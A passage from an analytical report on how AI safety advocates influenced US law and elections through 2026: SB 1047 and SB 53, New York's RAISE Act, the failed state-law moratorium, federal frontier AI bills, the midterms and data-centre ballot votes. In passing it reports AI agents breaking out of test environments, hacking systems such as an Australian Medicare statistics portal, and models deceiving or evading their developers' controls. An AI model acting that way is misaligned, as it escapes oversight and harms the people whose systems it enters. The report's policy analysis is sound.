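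| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Computing providers | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing emergency services office receives reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

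Advocates' most important loss was in the main duty placed on developers. SB 1047 would have let a court find a developer careless even if the developer's own policy allowed its conduct. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it handles a list of risks and then follow that description, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* accurately describes the law's duties as "disclosure and transparency obligations".

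The change in incident reporting also matters for more than the longer deadline, because SB 53 defines a critical incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model counts if it is aimed at the developer's controls and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody, such as an AI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, might therefore not count. SB 1047 included any autonomous behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, though a developer could still have argued that breaking into a statistics portal did not raise that risk.

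The maximum penalty, $1 million according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, looks small beside the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Under SB 1047, a developer could have faced a $10 million penalty for a first serious violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train.

Advocates did keep some provisions they cared about. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", the movement's central fear, among the catastrophic risks. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This requirement partly addresses Leicht's worry about dangerous models that companies keep in-house.

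Advocates lost some provisions late. A committee of the California Assembly analysed an earlier version of SB 53 that still required audits, though only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the audits but strengthened another part of the bill by lowering the harm threshold from 100 people to 50. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* singles out the "kill switch" and the audits as features of earlier proposals that the final law lacks.

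Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill too, and Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI opposed it less strongly than it had opposed SB 1047, but asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's.

Advocates therefore met the third test of influence, getting a law passed, mainly by asking for what careful companies already did. SB 53 says that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks as "an industry best practice". That makes the law less of a victory over the industry, but it still matters because companies can easily abandon voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to stop training under some conditions. Under SB 53, Anthropic can still change its framework, but it must publish the change and its justification within 30 days.

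### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path with one bill instead of two. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which both houses passed by large majorities in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

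Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Technology trade groups and investors opposed it, and Leading the Future later spent money against Bores when he ran for Congress. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of the safety-minded company Anthropic, said in June that the bill seemed too broad.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, as New York governors can do, and the changes brought it much closer to SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and will have a dedicated office in its financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended act, which takes effect in January 2027.

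Bores and his allies can claim credit for the parts of New York's law that are stricter than California's. But because the two laws are so similar, they are weaker evidence of advocates' influence than two separate victories would be. Hochul had a tested compromise to copy, and companies had already accepted most of it.

### How the moratorium lost by 99 to 1

Neither law would have been much use if Congress had passed a moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative, later admitted she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would have to accept the moratorium to get a share of new federal broadband money.

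The opponents had very different reasons:

- **State officials** wanted to keep their own powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, as did 17 Republican governors.
- **Child safety groups**, including Common Sense Media, feared losing state protections against harmful chatbots and online exploitation.
- **Steve Bannon** attacked the clause on his show as a gift to big technology companies.
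- **Senator Marsha Blackburn** of Tennessee wanted to protect a law in her state that stops people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices.
- **AI safety groups** wanted states to remain free to regulate frontier models while Congress did nothing.

Anthropic's position was closest to the safety groups'. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Amodei called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models.

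The coalition nearly split on 29 June, when Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the clause that exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Child safety groups and Bannon's allies condemned the deal because the exemptions had loopholes. Blackburn abandoned it the next day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the clause. Early on 1 July, 99 senators voted to remove it and only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep it.

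Fewer senators opposed the moratorium on principle than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted against his own clause once it was clear he would lose. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat and independent voted to remove the clause, only four Republicans had to join them. That gave Blackburn a great deal of power and made pressure from the right more useful than more letters from scientists.

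AI safety advocates helped organise the opposition, but they probably weren't decisive. The strongest evidence is the 29 June deal, which offered concessions on children and performers and almost nothing on catastrophic risk. Cruz evidently thought the votes he needed depended on the first two issues. The vote also fits Leicht's view that public attention is best at blocking laws.

The vote does not meet the third test, but Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. A ten-year moratorium would have made both laws difficult to enforce.

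### The executive order and what followed

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill with provisions on military AI but without a ban on state laws. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US tech policy roundup* describes disagreements between the parties in the same period over preemption in children's online safety bills.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules except in areas such as child safety, a concession to one of the groups that had defeated the moratorium.

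An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act just over a week later. The threat of lawsuits could still have discouraged other states from introducing bills, though that effect is hard to measure. The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which came more from concern about AI ethics than from fear of catastrophe, so the ethics and safety camps had the same opponent, at least on preemption.

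Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the White House's approach to AI starting in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. He writes that officials had previously dismissed national security risks from AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. The timing fits Leicht's account that the model's hacking abilities alarmed officials.

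### Federal bills move towards the states

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It borrowed the main idea of SB 53 and would require companies with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. In return, the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, even while federal officials opposed state laws.

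The moratorium fight had taught the safety movement to distrust preemption, as its response to the draft showed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group immediately called the plan too weak, and a fuller report on ArcaMax identifies the speaker as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. He praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good without narrower preemption.

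Others opposed the draft for their own reasons. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. Groups that agree on little else can therefore block a safety law as easily as they can block a moratorium.

Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act. Its supporters still wanted national rules, and Obernolte's office quotes the Democrat Scott Peters praising uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The bill relied on independent organisations to check the companies. Fathom, which promotes that approach, and the Alliance for a Better Future endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

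Members of Congress also took up narrower ideas from the movement. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, much as SB 1047 would have done. Another bill would have the government's AI testing centre track how far AI can improve itself. The Office of Congressman Whitesides calls this second bill a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees. The link between advocacy and a bill is unusually clear here, though the advocates worked for the industry.

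None of this activity produced a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Coxon resigned that month, and news outlets ran a burst of stories about rogue agents. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cited experts' warnings and the loss of control over AI agents as reasons to legislate. Two days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

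Proposals to preempt state AI laws survived the first weeks of alarm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. In October, a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Safety advocates widely criticised the draft. It was awkward for people who support cautious companies partly for their influence in Washington, because it showed how a company might use that influence.

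By December, the leading bills no longer included preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Backers | Who would check models | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
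| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan, with Obernolte no longer formally a sponsor | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |

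The SAFE AI Act goes well beyond SB 1047. It would cover models before internal use as well as before release, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. Maloy's support suggests that letting states go further appeals to some Republicans too, since she wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

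Hashim and colleagues call the three bills "an immensely positive sign", which is a reasonable judgement of what politicians are now willing to propose. As evidence of influence, the bills pass only the second test. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Unity, unlike allies or events

Unity does not seem to have been enough for the movement to win. It was more united behind SB 1047 than behind most causes, and it still lost. It was also united against the moratorium, which failed, but a majority of state attorneys general opposed the moratorium too, and the senators whose votes were in doubt cared more about children, musicians and states' rights.

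Allies with different aims were most useful for blocking legislation. Passing a law was harder because each ally had to accept the details. Such allies can still help pass one, as when a frontier AI company, a group opposed to concentrated economic power, and Encode all backed SB 53. But they agreed on disclosure, the least controversial part of the earlier bill.

Recent AI incidents help explain the change in Washington. Jacobs justified her bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited recent incidents alongside experts' warnings. But California and New York passed modest rules before Mythos and the rogue agents of 2026, so legislators evidently didn't need an accident to act, though they may need one to pass stricter rules.

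The bills' costs explain the state cases at least as well as any of these other factors. Newsom signed SB 53, which was cheap, after rejecting the expensive SB 1047, and Hochul accepted an expensive bill only after making it cheap. SB 1047 may also have helped SB 53 by making it look moderate to legislators who had already argued over the stricter version. The experiments on radical flanks didn't test this effect.

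These cases can't show how much the advocates mattered, because the cases are few and influenced one another. Nobody knows whether California's experts would have recommended transparency rules without the fight over SB 1047, or whether Blackburn would have abandoned her deal if the safety groups hadn't got involved. Much of the bargaining was private, and both advocates and companies have reasons to exaggerate their part in it.

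California may soon provide a better comparison. On 7 December 2026, legislators there introduced a package that would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, welcoming the state's willingness to act. If the package passes, the legislature will have approved a shutdown rule both before and after the incidents of 2026, and the main difference will be whether the governor signs it. But Newsom's term ends in January, so a signature could reflect either the incidents or the change of governor.

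## What the 2026 US elections showed

Advocates of stronger federal AI laws also tried to change who sits in Congress. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national elections with AI-related spending on both sides. Democrats won almost everywhere, candidates backed by the AI industry lost most of the close races, and nearly every community that voted on data centres voted against them. It is much less clear that voters had AI in mind when they chose their representatives.

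### Three networks of donors

Leading the Future wants a single, light national rulebook that overrides state laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (The Next Web, 2026). According to Gage, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that by mid-year Leading the Future had given $10 million to each of its two arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

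The method came from the cryptocurrency industry, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) explains. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake raised an enormous fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules, and gave money to friendly ones in both parties. Much of such a fund's power comes from the threat of spending, because a legislator who expects millions of dollars of attack ads may drop a bill before anyone buys them.

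Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. It wants binding rules for frontier developers and support from both parties, so it has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. Gage counts $40 million from Anthropic to a related non-profit, Public First Action, but Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own, and Anthropic researchers also gave to the super PACs. The restriction may not matter much, because a non-profit that pays for public education leaves its allies free to raise money for campaigns.

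The AI populists had two committees. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI industry employees and two unions that represent teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is a Democratic group led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Both committees object mainly to who controls AI, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic".

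The populists put AI in their advertisements, while the two larger networks mostly left it out. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on ads that largely avoided the subject. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, says most of the advertising by AI-funded groups was about healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. Their consultants evidently thought other subjects would win more votes. We can't learn what voters think about AI from most of this spending, because voters who saw the ads often had no way of knowing that they had anything to do with AI.

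Some people who distrust the AI industry did not see Public First as an ally. In March The Nation (2026) complained that super PACs funded by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all opposing candidates who had promised to take on the AI lobby, such as Nida Allam in North Carolina. Molly White, a technology industry critic who tracks its political spending, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the hostility "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The dispute over whether to support the more cautious companies therefore carried over into the elections.

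### Why the spending totals differ

Published figures for AI election spending count different things. The largest, $250 million in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), is mostly crypto money. Her later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That is consistent with the $79 million from White's tracker quoted in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

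| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI super PACs' reported spending for or against federal candidates, up to 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs' spending across 68 House and Senate seats |
| $185 million | The forum post | Money that AI companies and investors put into political committees, whether or not the committees had spent it |
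| $250 million | White | AI and crypto super PACs together |

The forum post's figure may also include money for state elections, which federal spending reports leave out. Meta, for example, funds super PACs that try to influence AI policy in Texas and California.

Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist committees. On that count, campaigners for stricter rules outspent the industry by more than $16 million, although they usually describe themselves as hopelessly outmatched. But Leading the Future, which launched with about $100 million in announced backing, still had just over $20 million in the bank at the end.

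The public record doesn't fully explain the large gap between those figures. Some of the launch money may have been promised but never paid, and salaries and general advertising don't count as spending on a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

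AI super PACs accounted for only about 2% of spending by outside groups on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts at $3.69 billion. They could still matter in a few places, and they spent much of their money in one.

### The Bores primary

In June, Alex Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future made him its main target. Sledge calculates that Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

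Other accounts give larger sums. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. The title of Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a higher total, which probably includes smaller groups such as Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Bores came second even though his supporters seem to have outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one.

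The winner, Micah Lasher, favours restrictions on the industry. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). According to Rogelberg's headline, he told both AI companies "to get lost". The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, because the group's attacks brought national attention to a quiet race.

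Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin campaigns for AI safety laws, and his explanation leaves out Public First's $15 million, which could have raised Bores's support without any backlash.

The race was an ambiguous warning to other legislators. Those who read only the headline would see that the author of an AI safety law had lost after the industry attacked him, and could miss that a co-sponsor of the same law had won. Sledge thinks the episode persuaded the industry's PACs to avoid publicity. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

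### Results in November

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, all long considered out of reach. The table shows the notable general-election results that Gage lists for each network.

| Network | Won | Lost |
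|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Candidates in safe seats, and Democrat Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Democrats Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Scott Wiener (California), and Republican Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (both Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) |
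| AI populists | All 11 of their campaigns against candidates | None |

Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where estimates of its spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim describes this as the only competitive race the network entered, while Gage counts three. They differ partly because the network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary.

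Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. Of the 13 candidates in the first two rows, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so someone who knew only their parties would have predicted 12 of the 13 results correctly. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by the safety network.

Public First had hoped to help elect people in both parties who would support frontier AI laws. Its failure with Republicans may give that party less reason to recruit more pro-safety candidates. But the pro-safety Republicans lost in a terrible year for their party, so their defeats don't show that voters disliked their position on AI.

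The AI populists' perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds. Both committees targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so their 11 successes involved 10 people, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the populists' money from that of the Democratic wave. Crypto groups had spent $64 million supporting Husted, and he still lost. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from California, so a national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat. That makes it the most interesting of the 11 successes, but it is only one race.

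Safe seats cause the opposite problem by making a losing side look successful. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives modest sums to candidates who are certain to win, earning goodwill and raising its success rate. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its overall win rate would be just as misleading.

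Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers evidence that AI hurt some candidates. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters. This would be more persuasive if Newsweek had compared them with the Republicans who kept their seats, because if most House Republicans are boosters, most of the losers will be too.

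In the same scores, a member's party predicted their position on data centres, but the two parties' average positions on safety, jobs, regulation and national security were close. Replacing Republicans with Democrats should therefore make Congress more hostile to data centres but may not change its average view of AI safety much.

### What voters said mattered

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) uses exit polls to argue that this was a data centre election. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, point out that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

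Polls that made people choose got very different results:

- Hashim and colleagues cite a *New York Times* and Siena poll in which less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, compared with 22% for the economy.
- They also cite a Reuters and Ipsos poll in which 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem.
- Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm. AI came last, with 1% saying it drove their vote.

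These results are compatible, because one voter can call several issues major factors. The exit poll shows that many voters considered AI and data centres a major factor, while the other polls suggest that very few would have voted differently without them. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction would have given the same answer.

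CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has the best evidence on whether data centres changed how people voted. In its exit polls, most people who opposed having a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, yet they overwhelmingly voted for Republican candidates, so party loyalty mattered more, at least for them.

Campaigns seem to have thought AI was worth mentioning. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime. One ad in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns pay for private polling, so their choice of ads is some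 evidence of what moves voters, but campaigns also copy one another.

Most of those messages were about money and power. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democratic House campaign committee's suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races mentioned AI and data centres, focusing particularly on tax breaks for developers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, said in a discussion reported by Mills that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control.

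### Whether safety advocates won

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its leader, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might." Hiscott and Hendrycks also call the election a success for advocates of regulation, though they admit it is unclear how much AI affected the races for Congress.

Hashim, the editor of Transformer, disagrees that this was "the AI election". A few days before the vote, he and his colleagues wrote that no candidate would be able to credibly say they won or lost because of AI. He held to this afterwards, except for certain local races and ballot measures. Transformer's main funder also funds much of the safety movement, so Hashim had some reason to claim a victory, which makes his caution more convincing.

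In response to polls that put AI near the bottom of voters' concerns, Carson argues that politicians win by "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate". Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have rarely been top issues for most voters but have decided some elections. A group of 1% of voters could decide a very close race but not a landslide. Nobody has yet shown that the voters who cared most about AI would otherwise have stayed at home or backed the other party.

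The advocates' best individual case is Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Senate race in Michigan. He had called for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and Curi reports that he described AI as the most important issue of the election. His victory shows that a candidate can win a battleground state with these positions. But he tied AI to jobs and affordability, and he won in a year when Democrats also took Kansas.

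Many Democrats ran ads about AI or data centres and others didn't, so researchers could test the advocates' claim more directly by comparing how much each group improved on the party's previous result in similar districts. They would have to account for how campaigns chose where to run those ads, perhaps because local people were already angry. A campaign that showed AI ads in randomly chosen neighbourhoods would provide more reliable evidence.

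The results can affect policy even if AI moved very few votes. Hashim thinks members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's super PACs now that Leading the Future has lost in South Carolina. He also points out that with 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster. He expects that within a few months the new Congress will pass a frontier AI law stronger than the FRONTIER Act.

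That forecast depends on Democrats agreeing with one another and on President Trump signing the bill. Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split under pressure to deliver visible results, because many different kinds of Democrats won. Those results would probably be lower bills and protected jobs rather than a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Forty of 41 votes against data centres

The local ballots gave a much clearer verdict, because people voted on data centres and nothing else. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists 41 contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them:

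- five complete bans;
- twelve partial bans, some of which covered only large data centres;
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine;
- seven others, including zoning rules and requirements for public votes on large projects.

Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal to review certain developments more closely. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory and had no legal force. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives the total for the year up to mid-November as 46 out of 47.

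These places were not typical of the country. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then planned for the year had come from citizens' petitions, so most were in places where opponents had already organised. The exact proportion is therefore weak evidence of how a random American town would vote. But in a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans also opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS found large majorities against one in every Senate battleground.

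The opposition also crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the discussion Mills reported that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed in the areas that voted for restrictions. This bipartisan opposition is closer to the broad coalition safety advocates want than anything in the congressional races.

### Is a vote against a data centre a vote about extinction?

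Very little suggests that people oppose data centres because they fear losing control of AI. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some worried about surveillance. When the moderators explained that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked well enough. Other objections concerned electricity bills, water and the environment. Mills does not report anyone in these groups mentioning a fear of losing control of AI.

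The wording of some measures also suggests local concerns. Grove City in Ohio now requires a public vote on any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. The rule would apply to a large enough factory, but not to a small laboratory training a dangerous model on rented computers elsewhere. Voters had also supported restrictions in all four contests held before Byrne's September count, so their opposition did not begin with the scares about rogue agents that autumn.

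AI could still have been part of the reason. Persily thought that people's objections to data centres were rational but that wider anxiety about AI affected how they saw the buildings. Annenberg's surveys cast some doubt on this, because opposition to nearby data centres rose sharply during 2026 while pessimism about AI did not. Merchant shares the populists' interpretation of the votes as a revolt against technology oligarchs, which fits the campaign ads better than fear of extinction does.

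The voters might slow AI down, whether or not they meant to. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. With less computing power, companies may train fewer large models, but they could also build elsewhere or serve fewer customers to keep training. People who voted to protect their water supply have no particular reason to care which of these happens.

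To help show what the votes meant, researchers could ask voters in places with a ballot measure how much they worry about extinction, bills, water, jobs and surveillance, and then check which worries predict their votes. If fear of extinction made no difference among people equally worried about their bills, the safety movement could not claim those votes.

Researchers could also compare data centres with other large developments. If towns just as often reject warehouses and factories that use as much land, water and power, AI has little to do with the opposition to data centres. In an experiment, researchers could describe to participants a data centre that would lower local bills and use almost no water. If participants still opposed it, they would have to have another reason, such as dislike of AI or distrust of the developer.

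The most direct test would be a vote on frontier AI. Ohio held almost half of November's data centre contests. If its voters also voted on whether companies must pass safety tests before releasing their most powerful models, researchers could compare the two results precinct by precinct. If a town banned data centres by a large majority but split evenly on safety tests, its data centre vote would have been about its own land and bills.
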